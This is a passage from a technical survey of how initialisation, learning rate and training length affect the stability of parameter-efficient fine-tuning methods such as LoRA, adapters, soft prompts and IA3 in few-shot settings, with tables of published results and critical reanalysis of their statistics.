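Li and colleagues tested this with T5-Base on four GLUE tasks, averaging three runs per setting. Giving B the same starting variance as A raised accuracy by up to 10 per cent at the lowest learning rates and by about 1 per cent near the best one. Standard deviations ranged from 0.01 to 0.4 and tended to be higher at low learning rates, where training converged less well. An initialisation that speeds up learning at those rates might therefore also reduce variation between runs, but the averages do not show whether it does.

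Giving both matrices nonzero starting values changes the model before training begins, because their product BA is no longer zero. The usual remedy is to subtract the starting product from the frozen weights. *GoRA* (2025) points out that anyone loading the tuned model must then make the same subtraction, and can't always recompute the starting product. Li and colleagues found the subtraction unnecessary at ordinary starting sizes. Leaving it out clearly lowered accuracy only when the starting values were at least eight times their usual size.

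Both analyses assume a single training example, a single trainable LoRA layer and a width that tends to infinity. They give an exponent for the learning rate but not its actual value. Stable features also don't guarantee a small spread between runs, since a layer's outputs can stay bounded at every width while accuracy differs by ten points between seeds. The connection with seeds is indirect, because an initialisation that works over a wider range of learning rates makes the chosen rate less likely to be close to one at which some runs fail. A later section covers this problem.

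### A computed direction at rank 1

The worked example suggests that the random draw matters most at rank 1. In *When Is Rank-1 Enough?*, Zhao, Han and Hovy (2026) replaced the random direction with a computed one, a method they call Gap-Init. They tuned BLIP-2, a model that takes images and text, to caption photographs from the COCO dataset. They reported CIDEr scores, which measure how closely a caption matches captions written by people. Over five seeds, ordinary rank-1 LoRA scored 135.37 ± 7.10 and Gap-Init scored 140.57 ± 1.44.

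Gap-Init relies on image and text vectors occupying separate regions inside such a model. It passes 256 image–caption pairs through the frozen model and, in each layer, averages the difference between the text vector and the image vector. It then scales this average to length one, places it in B and sets A to zero, so the model still starts out unchanged.

None of the five ordinary LoRA runs can have been useless, although Zhao and colleagues describe some of them as collapsing. Five scores with a mean of 135.37 and a standard deviation of 7.10 cannot include one below about 121, so the score of 98.08 that the paper gives for rank-1 LoRA in its main comparison must come from a different run. One score of 122.7 and four of 138.5 would produce the reported mean and deviation, so Gap-Init may appear steadier only because ordinary LoRA had one poor run in five and Gap-Init had none.

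Zhao and colleagues' explanation also does not quite fit their baseline. They argue that a random direction in B is almost perpendicular to the gap between images and text, which weakens the useful gradient. But ordinary LoRA starts with B at zero, and B's first step follows the gradient of the output. The random matrix is A, which restricts the input side. Gap-Init therefore changes both the direction and which matrix starts at zero. A control with a random B and a zero A would have separated the two effects.

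Other results in the paper suggest that rank 1 does not always need a special direction. DoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the length and direction of the weights separately, scored 140.51 at rank 1. On the larger Qwen2-VL-7B, a random start scored 143.67 and Gap-Init 144.11. On Gemma3-4B, Gap-Init led by 4.9 points after one epoch and by 0.7 after five, which is consistent with training gradually correcting a poor start.

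A badly estimated direction can be worse than a random one. When the gap was estimated from 16 image–caption pairs, Gap-Init scored 109.99, lower than any of the five random starts could have scored. It scored 108.85 with pairs from a different dataset. COCO also has far more training examples than a few-shot task, so the experiment gives little support for using Gap-Init with few labels.

### Starts computed from the weights or the data

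Several methods reduce the influence of the random seed by replacing LoRA's random start with directions that should suit the model or the task. They often use a singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into rank-one pieces and orders them by size. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) describes PiSSA as using the largest pieces of the pretrained weight matrix and MiLoRA as using the smallest. LoRA-GA decomposes the gradient G instead, so that the first LoRA update resembles the first update of full fine-tuning.

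In the most relevant test, Subedi, Shen and Zhao (2026, *When Does Subspace Direction Matter for LoRA?*) tuned BERT-base at rank 8 on six classification tasks, with 16 to 256 labelled examples in total and three seeds. Every method started with the same classification head. The table gives the average score over the six tasks, in points.

| Start | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
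| Random A, standard size | 38.5 | 39.1 | 43.8 | 50.1 | 59.9 |
| Random A, about ten times larger | 40.2 | 42.8 | 48.8 | 56.6 | 61.8 |
| PiSSA, rescaled | 38.3 | 39.5 | 42.6 | 49.9 | 58.1 |
| LoRA-GA, rescaled | 38.3 | 39.1 | 42.7 | 50.5 | 60.1 |
| LoRA-GA, as released | 42.7 | 45.2 | 52.3 | 58.3 | 63.6 |
| Main directions of the activations | 41.5 | 44.5 | 54.6 | 60.6 | 63.1 |
| PivotLoRA | 45.1 | 50.0 | 57.5 | 60.6 | 64.1 |

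Rescaled PiSSA beat the main baseline, the larger random A, in two of the 30 combinations of task and data size, and rescaled LoRA-GA beat it in five. However, the size of the starting values had a large effect. Making a random A larger added 5 points at 64 labels. The software shrank all computed starting values by a common factor, and without that shrinking LoRA-GA beat both random baselines on average at every data size. For PiSSA, the shrinking made little difference in a check on three tasks.

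The learning rate explains another part of the differences. On three of the tasks, with 64 labels, PiSSA trailed LoRA by 10.2 points at the shared learning rate but by only 1.6 after Subedi and colleagues tuned the rate for each method. The same tuning reduced PivotLoRA's lead over LoRA from 13.9 points to 4.5. Reported gains from a new initialisation are therefore hard to interpret unless the baseline was tuned in the same way.

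Even so, the initial directions of A's rows seem to matter when there are very few labels. Subedi and colleagues' PivotLoRA passes the training examples through the frozen model and collects each layer's vectors at the position BERT uses for classification. It sets the rows of A to the directions in which these vectors vary most. After three epochs, it replaces the rows with perpendicular ones that span the same space and adjusts B so that BA does not change. This step also increases the magnitude of A about twelvefold, which could account for some of the method's gain. Without this step, initialising A with the activation directions still beat the main baseline in 24 of the 30 settings.

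A measurement similar to the worked example supports this. Subedi and colleagues calculated how much of the difference between the classes' average vectors each initialisation captured. Eight random directions in BERT's 768 dimensions would capture about 1 per cent. With 64 labels, the activation directions captured 84 per cent on the news task AG News, 67 per cent on SST-2 and 29 per cent on RTE. PivotLoRA beat LoRA on these tasks by 19.4, 14.3 and 1.8 points, in that order. Across seven tasks, the correlation between the captured share and the gain was 0.93.

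Better initialisation raised the average score but did not reliably reduce the spread between runs. Subedi and colleagues compared LoRA with PivotLoRA in seven settings, using five seeds for each. PivotLoRA had a higher average in all seven, but its standard deviation was smaller than LoRA's in three and larger in four. On AG News with 64 labels, the standard deviation was 3.2 points for LoRA and 2.2 for PivotLoRA, while on SST-2 with 32 labels it was 2.6 for LoRA and 6.4 for PivotLoRA. With five runs, none of the seven differences in standard deviation is significant. When they tuned Llama 3.1 on 128 GSM8K examples, three runs of LoRA gave 28.7 ± 0.2 and three of PivotLoRA gave 33.2 ± 2.5.

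An initialisation computed from a few labelled examples depends on which examples are used. Over ten sets of 64 SST-2 examples, the share that the activation directions captured ranged from 19 to 82 per cent. Even the worst set gave a far better initialisation than a random draw.

Zhang, Chu and colleagues try to account for this sampling error directly. Write Δ for the change in the weights that the task requires. With a single output, their method LoRA-DA chooses directions that make

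J⁻¹/N − ΔΔᵀ

as small as possible. Here N is the number of examples and J is the Fisher information, which measures how precisely the data determine each direction. The second term favours directions in which the weights need to change, and the first penalises directions that the data determine poorly. The penalty grows as N shrinks, which is what one would want with scarce data.

The published tests of LoRA-DA used 100,000 examples or more, and it beat ordinary LoRA by 0.4 points on commonsense questions. Subedi and colleagues wrote their own version for few-shot tuning, and it scored 0.6 to 13.1 points lower than LoRA in all ten settings they tried. This suggests that the idea works poorly with few examples, but their version simplified the Fisher information, so the original might perform differently.

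The starting matrices can also come from earlier training. In *D²LoRA*, Seraj, Mohajeri and Dousti (2025) first trained LoRA matrices for Llama 3.1 on 40,000 general examples, then continued on the target task. When the task was generating titles for economics papers, this raised the ROUGE score, a measure of word overlap, from 24.8 to 26.9 with 1,000 examples and from 29.8 to 30.0 with 5,000. Every run on the target task can begin from the same saved matrices, which removes the random draw of A. Seraj and colleagues report average performance, so the effect on variation between runs is still unknown.

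### Adapters that start near the identity

An adapter's output, W_up f(W_down h) + h, starts out close to its input h because the initial weights have a standard deviation of only 0.01. Suppose the entries of h are about 1 in size, the width is 768, the bottleneck is 64 and f sets negative values to zero. The entries of W_down h are about 0.01 × √768 = 0.28 in size. After f and W_up, the adapter adds random values of about 0.016, or 1.6 per cent of the size of h.

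This disturbance grows with the square of the standard deviation. At 0.1 instead of 0.01, the same adapter would add random values about 1.5 times as large as its input in every layer, and the pretrained model's features would be lost before training began. Houlsby and colleagues found that accuracy on MNLI and CoLA was steady for standard deviations below about 0.01 and fell when the starting values were too large.

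Runs that start near the identity behave almost the same at first, but each still has different random directions in W_down. With a bottleneck of 64, these directions capture on average 8 per cent of a useful direction in 768 dimensions, with a relative spread of 17 per cent between draws. With a bottleneck of 12, they capture 1.6 per cent, with a relative spread of 40 per cent. On COPA, Chen and colleagues found that smaller adapters varied less between seeds, although these figures imply that they should vary more. Something other than the random draw of these directions therefore probably caused most of the variation between seeds.

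### The random classification head

Even BitFit depends on the starting values of a new classification head. These values affect both the head's first predictions and how training first changes the rest of the model.

With two classes, the head has one weight vector per class, w_1 and w_2. Let p_1 be the probability that the model gives to class 1, and let y_1 be 1 if that is the right answer and 0 otherwise. For the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient that reaches the text's vector h is

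(p_1 − y_1)(w_1 − w_2).

Every example therefore pushes h along the same line, w_1 − w_2, in one direction for class 1 and in the other for class 2. This line initially depends on the random seed, so until the head has learned something useful, the biases, adapters or LoRA matrices below it learn to separate the classes along a random line.

The head can also account for most of the trained parameters. Hugging Face's widely used Transformers library gives RoBERTa-base a head with an additional layer of 768 × 768 weights, which also starts at random. With its biases, that layer has 590,592 parameters, several times as many as BitFit trains in the body of the model. In the COPA runs where Chen and colleagues changed only the starting values, the head was the only part of a BitFit model that started differently, yet accuracy still varied.

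A natural-language prompt avoids the need for a new head, because the model scores the label words with its existing word-prediction layer. If the label words are "great" and "terrible", the random w_1 − w_2 in the gradient above becomes the difference between that layer's vectors for the two words. This difference already has a relevant meaning and is the same for every seed.

A generative model also avoids a randomly initialised classification head, but only if it generates the label as text. Subedi and colleagues instead attached a new head to Llama for their classification tests.

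If a new head is needed, a single linear layer can start at zero. All classes then have equal probability. The first step changes only the head, which has a nonzero gradient, and moves it towards the difference between the average vectors of the classes in the first batch. Starting at zero removes the randomness in the head's initial weights, but none of the studies above measured whether this reduces the variation between runs.

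Runs still vary when none of the starting values are random. In the Llama 3 benchmark of Belanec and colleagues, neither BitFit nor IA3 had any randomly initialised parameters, but their scores on CB still had standard deviations of several points. Data order, dropout and hardware can produce different results from the same starting values.

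## Initialising soft prompts and starting from parameters trained on other tasks

At the start of training, LoRA and adapters leave the pretrained model exactly or nearly as it was, but a soft prompt can't. It puts extra vectors in front of the text, and attention gives them some weight whatever they contain, even if every entry is zero. The prompt's starting values therefore affect both the model's output before training and which solutions training can easily reach.

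### Why a random prompt is hard to train

A random vector is unlike the word embeddings that the frozen layers were trained on. In T5-Base, where embeddings have 768 numbers, a random vector centred on zero typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.04 with any given word's embedding, which makes the two almost perpendicular. Training seems to move prompts towards word embeddings. When Lester and colleagues looked up the vocabulary entries closest to a trained prompt vector, they found tight groups such as "technology", "technologies" and "technological", but they found no such groups around random vectors. If a prompt starts from random vectors, training has to make this whole move using only the few labelled examples.

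The prompt can also influence the text only through attention. Suppose that a text position has the query q. With prompt keys and values P_k and P_v in front of the ordinary K and V, the attention output at that position is

(1 − λ) Attn(q, K, V) + λ Attn(q, P_k, P_v),

where λ is the share of attention that goes to the prompt. If λ is 1 per cent, even a large change in the prompt's values hardly changes the output. Training can raise λ by moving the keys closer to q, but frozen weights compute q. An adapter, by contrast, changes the vector at every position directly.

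In prompt tuning, the trainable vectors enter only at the bottom of the model, and the gradient has to travel back to them through every layer. If g is the gradient at the top of L layers and J_l is the matrix of derivatives of layer l, the gradient at the prompt is

J_1ᵀ J_2ᵀ … J_Lᵀ g.

A LoRA matrix near the top receives a gradient that has passed through only a few of these layers. Li and Liang compared tuning only at the input with tuning at every layer by training GPT-2 to describe restaurants from tables of facts. Ten trainable vectors at the input scored 62.2 BLEU (a measure of word overlap with reference texts), while a prefix at every layer scored 69.7. The training set had about 50,000 examples, so scarce data does not explain the gap.

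Prompt tuning is also slow. Lester and colleagues trained for 30,000 steps with a batch size of 32, which amounts to 3,840 passes through CB's 250 training examples.

### Starting from words and class labels

The simplest remedy is to start the soft prompt from embeddings of words already in the model's vocabulary. In 2021, Lester and colleagues compared three starting points (random numbers, common words and class labels) in five sizes of T5, using the full SuperGLUE training sets and three runs. Class labels worked best and random numbers worst. The gaps were large in the smaller models and disappeared at 11 billion parameters.

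The first two or three vectors of a soft prompt may matter far more than the rest. Lester and colleagues used prompts of 100 vectors and, once they ran out of class labels, initialised the rest with common words. CB has three labels, so the two word-based initialisations differed in only three vectors. After training, those vectors were often still closest to the labels they had started from. A label in the prompt probably primes the model to produce one of the allowed answers.

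No choice of starting values for the prompt helps if the frozen model is unsuitable. T5's original pretraining teaches it to fill gaps in text, using special markers. With only this pretraining, several mid-sized models never learned to produce a valid label on many tasks. They copied pieces of the input or produced nothing, and so scored zero. Scores varied little over three runs, so another seed would not have helped. Lester and colleagues solved the problem by training the whole model to continue ordinary text for another 100,000 steps before tuning the prompt.

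With only 100 training examples, Li and Liang tested initialising the prefix from real words. They passed the words through the model and used the resulting keys and values as the starting prefix, so training began from a state the model could have produced itself. Random initialisation gave low scores that varied widely, and real words did much better. Words relevant to the task, such as "summarization", did slightly better than irrelevant ones such as "elephant", but both did better than random values.

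Their random baseline may have been unusually weak because it used numbers between 0 and 1. Two long vectors of such numbers have a cosine similarity of about 0.75, since all their entries are positive, so the prefix positions started out pointing in similar directions. Numbers centred on zero would have given more varied directions.

### A skip connection around the generating network

Razdaibiedina, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Residual Prompt Tuning*, found that a generating network like those in prefix tuning and P-tuning can make prompt tuning worse, and changed its design. They pass each prompt vector P_i through a small two-layer network φ and add the original vector back:

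P_i′ = φ(P_i) + P_i.

This has the same structure as an adapter, but it acts on the prompt instead of the text. All prompt vectors share one network, and after training one keeps only the P_i′. The skip connection adds P_i to the network's output φ(P_i), which gives the gradient a direct route to P_i. If g is the gradient at P_i′ and J is the matrix of derivatives of φ, then P_i receives (I + J)ᵀg. Without the skip connection it would receive only Jᵀg, which depends on a network that starts with random weights.

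The table shows average SuperGLUE scores over three runs with ten prompt vectors.

| Method | T5-Large | T5-Base | BERT-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt tuning | 68.7 | 62.5 | 57.7 |
| With a feed-forward network | 61.2 | 61.4 | 58.0 |
| With an LSTM | 43.2 | 30.7 | 57.9 |
| With a network and skip connection | 71.4 | 65.2 | 61.2 |

Most of the gain on T5-Large comes from one task, WSC, where the score rose from 31.0 to 50.4. That adds 2.4 points to the average of eight tasks, but the higher score is still below the majority-class score of 63.5.

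Razdaibiedina and colleagues also report a gain of 7 points for T5-Base with 100 vectors, but this comparison is unfair. They took the baseline from earlier papers, which used a later version of T5 pretrained without labelled tasks. Their own runs used the original T5, whose pretraining included labelled tasks. In PEFT-Bench, Belanec and colleagues criticise soft prompt papers for similar reasons when they copy baselines from earlier work.

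The skip connection made the choice of starting values matter less on CB but more on RTE. On CB, starting from words instead of random numbers raised the score by 4.5 points for plain prompt tuning and by 0.3 with the skip connection. On RTE, the difference was zero for plain prompt tuning and 3.1 points with the skip connection. Averaged over the four tasks tested, the skip connection reduced the difference from 1.5 points to 0.8, but this is weak evidence with only three runs.

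The evidence on learning rates is stronger. With the skip connection, the average SuperGLUE score of T5-Large changed by less than 2 points between learning rates of 0.01 and 10. The method also beat plain prompt tuning by 7 points with five examples per class and by 2 points with twenty. These are differences between averages, so they don't show whether results varied less between runs.

### Pretraining the prompt on unlabelled text

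In the most direct few-shot test, initialising soft prompts from word embeddings reduced variation between runs on SST-2 but also lowered the average score. In *PPT*, Gu, Han and colleagues (2021) tuned prompts for the 11-billion-parameter T5 with 32 training examples, 32 validation examples and five seeds. Random initialisation scored 70.5 ± 15.5 on SST-2, while four kinds of word-based initialisation, including class labels, scored between 57.0 and 58.9, with standard deviations of 2.7 to 4.2.

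Word-based starts look steadier here only because the prompts learned so little from them, where guessing would score about 50. A random start sometimes worked well. For example, three runs at 82 and two at 53.5 would give about the reported mean and deviation. Gu and colleagues tried the same starts on BoolQ, but that comparison is uninformative because all five starts averaged within about 5 points of the majority-class score of 62.2.

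This seems to conflict with Lester and colleagues' finding that initialisation makes no difference at 11 billion parameters. The amount of data probably explains the discrepancy, since they used full training sets. With thousands of examples, training can correct a poor initialisation, as it can for a random LoRA matrix.

Gu and colleagues' remedy is to train the prompt on unlabelled text first, with the model frozen. They turn the text into exercises with the same format as the later task:

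- For tasks with two sentences, the model says whether the second directly follows the first ("yes"), comes from elsewhere in the same document ("maybe") or comes from another document ("no").
- For multiple-choice tasks, it picks the sentence next to a given one from six candidates, four of which come from other documents.
- For sentiment tasks, it predicts labels that a smaller model has assigned to sentences.

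This method requires a large body of text (Gu and colleagues used 10 gigabytes) and one long training run for each format. Gu and colleagues also tried a unified version that rewrites every task as multiple choice, so one prompt can serve them all. In the table, RACE-m is a reading-comprehension exam with four options per question, and a "written prompt" is ordinary text such as "It was" followed by a blank.

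| Method | SST-2 | RACE-m | BoolQ | RTE | CB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | 70.5 ± 15.5 | 34.7 ± 8.2 | 61.0 ± 5.3 | 53.5 ± 3.5 | 50.7 ± 4.1 |
| Random start and written prompt | 87.6 ± 6.6 | 53.5 ± 8.2 | 79.8 ± 1.5 | 56.8 ± 2.6 | 66.5 ± 7.2 |
| Pretrained prompt | 93.5 ± 0.3 | 60.0 ± 1.2 | 66.4 ± 5.7 | 58.9 ± 1.6 | 71.2 ± 6.2 |
| Pretrained and written prompt | 93.8 ± 0.1 | 62.5 ± 0.9 | 82.0 ± 1.0 | 59.8 ± 3.2 | 73.2 ± 7.0 |
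| Unified pretrained prompt | 94.4 ± 0.3 | 58.0 ± 0.9 | 76.0 ± 2.7 | 65.8 ± 2.1 | 82.2 ± 5.4 |
| Full fine-tuning | 91.4 ± 0.8 | 62.9 ± 3.9 | 80.8 ± 2.4 | 64.1 ± 2.0 | 86.5 ± 5.3 |

On SST-2 and RACE-m, pretraining the prompt raised the score and cut the standard deviation across seeds by far more than a factor of about 3.1, the smallest reduction detectable with five seeds. This is some of the clearest evidence that better starting values can reduce variation between runs. The standard deviation did not fall on BoolQ or CB, although on CB the randomly initialised prompt may have given fairly consistent scores because it learned less.

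The SST-2 result relied on labelled data as well as unlabelled text. The smaller model that labelled the sentences had been trained on Yelp reviews with star ratings, so the prompt had already been trained on sentiment classification before it was tuned on the 32 examples. The RACE-m exercises needed no labels, so that result is better evidence of how much unlabelled text can help.

A written prompt takes almost no effort and gave much of the gain. On BoolQ it helped much more than pretraining did. The choice of label words also matters. With "It was" in the prompt, SST-2 accuracy was 87.6 with "good" and "bad", 76.3 when Gu and colleagues swapped the two words, and 60.0 with "dog" and "cat". But a written prompt does not always make results more consistent between runs. On CCPM, a Chinese multiple-choice task, it raised the average from 31.0 to 46.6 but also raised the deviation from 9.7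 to 15.0. Pretraining the prompt gave 85.4 ± 0.6.

### Reusing a prompt from another task

A prompt can also start from one already trained on a different labelled task. It must come from the same frozen model, because its vectors have no meaning for another model. In *SPoT*, Vu, Lester and colleagues (2021) trained source prompts for T5-Base, then continued training them on the SuperGLUE tasks with three seeds. The table shows average SuperGLUE scores for some of their sources.

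| Source of the starting prompt | SuperGLUE score |
|---|---|
| None (common words) | 66.6 ± 0.2 |
| Eight GLUE tasks | 73.2 ± 0.3 |
| MNLI only | 72.6 ± 0.8 |
| Unlabelled text | 67.7 ± 0.3 |
| SuperGLUE itself | 66.6 ± 0.2 |
| All of the above and more | 67.9 ± 0.9 |
| Three translation tasks | 65.3 ± 0.1 |
| Six commonsense tasks | 64.0 ± 0.4 |

Large inference datasets such as MNLI, with 393,000 examples, made good sources. Starting from a prompt trained on commonsense or translation tasks gave worse results than starting from common words, even after 262,144 steps on the target task. On GLUE, however, translation prompts raised the average from 81.2 to 82.4, so a source can help on some tasks and hurt on others. Even training the source prompt on SuperGLUE itself brought no gain, which Vu and colleagues attribute to the small size of its datasets.

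The paper measures its headline gain of 10.1 points against ordinary prompt tuning for 30,000 steps, which scored 63.1. Training for longer accounts for 3.5 points of the gain and the source prompt for 6.6. The source prompt's effect on stability also depends on training length. After 30,000 steps, it reduced the deviation of the GLUE average from 1.7 to 0.2. After the longer training, the deviation was 0.2 with the source prompt and 0.4 without it, a difference too small to establish from three runs.

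To find a good source prompt without trying them all, Vu and colleagues train a prompt on the target task for 10,000 steps and compare it with stored prompts from other tasks. Over ten target tasks, starting from the most similar of 48 stored prompts raised the average score from 74.7 to 76.7. Trying the 15 most similar and keeping the best result for each task gave 80.0. However, they chose and scored the results on the same small validation sets, so some of the extra gain is luck. Starting from a weighted average of the three most similar prompts needs only one final run per task and scored 76.6.

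The smallest of those targets had 250 examples. Belanec, Ostermann and colleagues (2024), in *Task Prompt Vectors*, went down to a handful, and also tested a way of combining sources. A task prompt vector is the change that training makes to a prompt:

τ = P_trained − P_start.

One can add τ, or the sum of several such vectors, to a new random start and continue training from there. Summing vectors combines separately trained tasks without joint training. The table gives F1 scores for T5-Base with 100 labelled examples in total, over three random starts. SciTail and SNLI are inference tasks, and AG News and Yahoo Answers are topic-classification tasks.

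| Target | Random start | Better source | Worse source | Both vectors added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciTail | 75.6 ± 0.5 | 87.8 ± 0.9 (MNLI) | 77.7 ± 1.3 (QNLI) | 88.1 ± 0.9 |
| SNLI | 47.6 ± 1.9 | 80.8 ± 0.4 (MNLI) | 49.1 ± 0.9 (QNLI) | 80.3 ± 0.3 |
| AG News | 50.4 ± 11.2 | 83.4 ± 0.6 (DBPedia) | 65.7 ± 5.6 (TREC) | 83.0 ± 0.9 |
| Yahoo Answers | 27.6 ± 10.6 | 61.3 ± 1.1 (DBPedia) | 36.5 ± 8.7 (TREC) | 61.1 ± 0.9 |

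On the two topic tasks, a good source raised the score by more than 30 points and cut the deviation by a factor of more than nine, which is a clear difference even with three runs. The worse sources raised the score much less and left most of the spread on Yahoo Answers. Adding both vectors gave a score within a point of the better source every time, which is useful when the better source isn't known in advance.

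No single source in these experiments did worse than a random start. This differs from the results of Vu and colleagues, perhaps because all the sources were at least loosely related to their targets. A random start with 100 examples also performed much worse than starting from common words and training for a long time on full datasets, so even a mediocre source could beat the random start.

Mixing source prompts can still lower scores badly. ATTEMPT, an earlier method that learns how to weight several source prompts for each input, scored 20.7 on AG News and 8.1 on Yahoo Answers, far below a random start. Belanec and colleagues gave it only two source prompts and think it needs many good ones.

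Their sixth target, the sentiment task SST-5, is a poor test of transfer from SST-2 because the sentences in both datasets come from the same collection. A prompt trained on SST-2 scored 94.0 on SST-5 without further training, about the same as on SST-2 itself. That is far above the 58.5 that Gu and colleagues got on five-way SST-5 with the full training set and a much larger model, so this version probably had only two classes.

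### Pretraining IA3 on many tasks

Parameters other than prompts can start from earlier training too. Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022), in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, presented a recipe called T-Few, which uses T0, a version of T5 already trained on many labelled tasks written as text. T-Few first trains IA3's rescaling vectors on a mixture of tasks, then continues training them on the new task's few examples.

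On RAFT, a benchmark of practical classification tasks with 50 labelled examples each, T-Few beat the best previous result by 6 percentage points and was the first method to exceed the human score. It used the same settings for every task, which is useful when the validation set is tiny. But it needs labelled data from many other tasks, or vectors that someone else has trained.

Pretraining IA3's vectors probably helps by leaving less to learn from the new examples. It can't help by avoiding an unlucky random initialisation, because the vectors normally all start at one. T-Few's RAFT score doesn't show how much its results vary between seeds.

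### Larger models and the choice of start

Model size alone did not remove the sensitivity. Gu and colleagues' 11-billion-parameter T5 had a deviation of 15.5 on SST-2 with a randomly initialised prompt and 32 examples. With the full SST-2 training set, the same model and method scored 96.8 ± 0.1. On CB, where the full set has only 250 examples, the deviation was still 5.6.

More recent models have given steady results when trained on plenty of data. In their work on task prompt vectors, Belanec and colleagues prompt-tuned Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and DeepSeek-LLM (7 billion) on 13 full datasets, each from three random starts. The largest deviation was 1.6 points for Llama and 1.9 for DeepSeek. On RTE, the smallest of these datasets, T5-Base scored 50.3 ± 4.2, close to guessing, while Llama scored 89.7 ± 0.3 and DeepSeek 84.3 ± 0.7.

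Belanec and colleagues also took the vector τ from one random start and added it to a different random start, without further training. For Llama and DeepSeek, this changed the average score by at most 0.4 points on any task. T5-Base lost 7.8 points on MRPC and 69 on TREC. One possible explanation is that training moves the newer models' prompts so far that the starting point contributes little to the final vectors.

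These results don't settle the few-shot case, because even RTE has nearly 2,500 training examples and the tests with 100 or fewer used only T5-Base. PEFT-Bench did train Llama 3 on small datasets, but prompt tuning often stayed close to the untuned model, so its deviations reveal little about the effect of initialisation. The prompts were initialised from word embeddings, but the learning rate was 0.00005, compared with 0.3 in the experiments of Lester and colleagues. Learning rates are not strictly comparable across models and optimisers, but with a rate 6,000 times smaller, it is quite possible that the prompts barely learned.

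## How training collapses, and the part played by learning rate and training length

Learning rate and training length both strongly affect how often runs fail, and they are the easiest settings to change. A learning rate that is too low leaves a soft prompt close to where it started, while one that is too high can do more harm, producing a model that gives every input the same label or writes nothing.

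### What a failed run looks like

In the most common failure, the training loss stays near its starting value and the model predicts one label for every input. A model that ignores its input gets its lowest loss by giving each label a probability equal to its frequency. With K equally common labels, the usual cross-entropy loss is then ln K, which is 0.69 for two labels and 1.10 for three. If two labels are split 63 to 37, it is 0.66. A loss that never drops below this value means the model has learned nothing from the texts. The runs stuck at the majority-class score on WSC probably failed this way.

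In other runs, the loss falls for a while and then jumps. Suppose the loss is λθ²/2, where θ is the only parameter and λ is the curvature. Each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies θ by 1 − ηλ. If η is above 2/λ, θ moves further from the minimum with every step. The curvature changes during training, so a learning rate that was low enough for the first hundred steps may be too high later. Adam computes its steps differently but can also overshoot.

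Generative models can also fail by writing empty or malformed text. Evaluation software scores an empty answer as wrong or as zero, so you can't tell it from a wrong label by the score alone, but you can by reading twenty raw outputs.

Unlike a collapsed model, an overfitted model fits its training data. Its training loss approaches zero while its validation loss rises. Validation accuracy may not fall, because it doesn't depend on how much probability the model gives a wrong answer. In a two-class task, a wrong answer given 60 per cent probability has a loss of 0.92 and one given 99 per cent has a loss of 4.6, but each counts as one error.

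| Failure | Training loss | Gradient norm | Predictions | Check first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never starts learning | Flat, near ln K | Large at the top, tiny in lower layers | One label for nearly every input | Learning rate, warm-up, whether the whole head is trainable |
| Diverges | Falls, then jumps | Spikes around the jump | Sensible at early checkpoints, useless later | Learning rate |
| Writes broken text | Often high | Often spikes earlier | Empty, repeated or not a valid label | Raw outputs, then learning rate |
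| Learns too slowly | Still falling at the end | Steady | Close to the untuned model's | Number of steps, or a higher rate |
| Overfits | Near zero | Near zero | Right on training data, confidently wrong on some new texts | Earlier checkpoints |

The gradient norm is the overall size of the gradient. The first entry in its column comes from measurements on fully fine-tuned models, and the others are typical patterns. It is best to record the norm for each layer before any clipping (a common safeguard that shrinks large gradients to a fixed maximum).

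A mistake in the set-up can cause similar symptoms. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) found that one set of their LoRA runs had trained only the last layer of a new classification head and left the rest at random values. They corrected the configuration and repeated the runs.

### Explanations from full fine-tuning

The best-known account of failed runs comes from two 2020 papers on full fine-tuning. At the time, researchers mostly blamed small datasets or catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities as it learns a new task. In *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) argued that both often accompany failed runs but don't cause the failures or the variation between runs. They trained the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT with 25 random seeds per setting.

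The forgetting explanation was tested by putting the pretrained weights back into failed BERT models, layer by layer from the top. Restoring about 10 of the 24 layers was often enough to recover the model's ability to predict hidden words, so the damage was mostly near the top. The failed models also had a training loss close to 0.69 on RTE, which is the loss from guessing evenly between its two classes. They had not learned the new task, so learning it can hardly have displaced the old ability.

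The gradients suggested a different explanation. In a failed run on RTE, only the top layers had sizeable gradients, and those in the lower layers almost vanished, so training kept changing the classifier and top layers but hardly changed the rest. A successful run also began with small gradients in the lower layers, but they started to grow after about 70 steps and ended nearly 100 times as large as in the failed run. Mosbach and colleagues saw the same pattern in RoBERTa and ALBERT. The pattern shows what happens inside the model during a failed run, but doesn't explain why some seeds fail and others succeed.

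### The missing correction in Adam

One likely cause was a detail of the optimiser. Adam keeps a running average m of each parameter's gradient g and another, v, of its square:

m_t = 0.9 m_(t−1) + 0.1 g_t,  v_t = 0.999 v_(t−1) + 0.001 g_t².

Adam's running averages of the gradient (m_t) and the squared gradient (v_t) both start at zero, so they are too small at first. Standard Adam corrects for this by dividing m_t by 1 − 0.9^t and v_t by 1 − 0.999^t. It then moves the parameter by the learning rate η times the corrected m_t over the square root of the corrected v_t. The original BERT code left out the correction, and several widely used libraries copied the omission.

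At the first step, m is 0.1g and v is 0.001g². With the correction, they become g and g², so every parameter moves by exactly η. Without it, the parameter moves by η × 0.1/√0.001, which is about 3.2η. At step t, the uncorrected update is larger than the corrected one by a factor of

(1 − 0.9^t)/√(1 − 0.999^t).

| Step | 1 | 12 | 47 | 100 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected update ÷ corrected update | 3.2 | 6.6 | 4.6 | 3.2 | 1.3 | 1.03 |

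The excess grows before it shrinks because m approaches its full size within a few dozen steps, while v takes thousands. Warm-up, which raises the learning rate gradually from zero, offsets only part of the excess. Three epochs on RTE in batches of 16 take 468 steps, so a 10 per cent warm-up ends at about step 47. At that point, an uncorrected run with a nominal rate of 0.00002 takes steps as large as a corrected run would at 0.00009.

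Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning*, trained BERT-large with and without the correction on four small datasets, using 50 seeds. Without the correction, 48 per cent of the RTE runs scored below 55 per cent, which is close to guessing. Adding it made scores vary far less on all four datasets. Training on the very large MNLI dataset had seemed stable partly because most of its steps come after the factor has fallen to about one.

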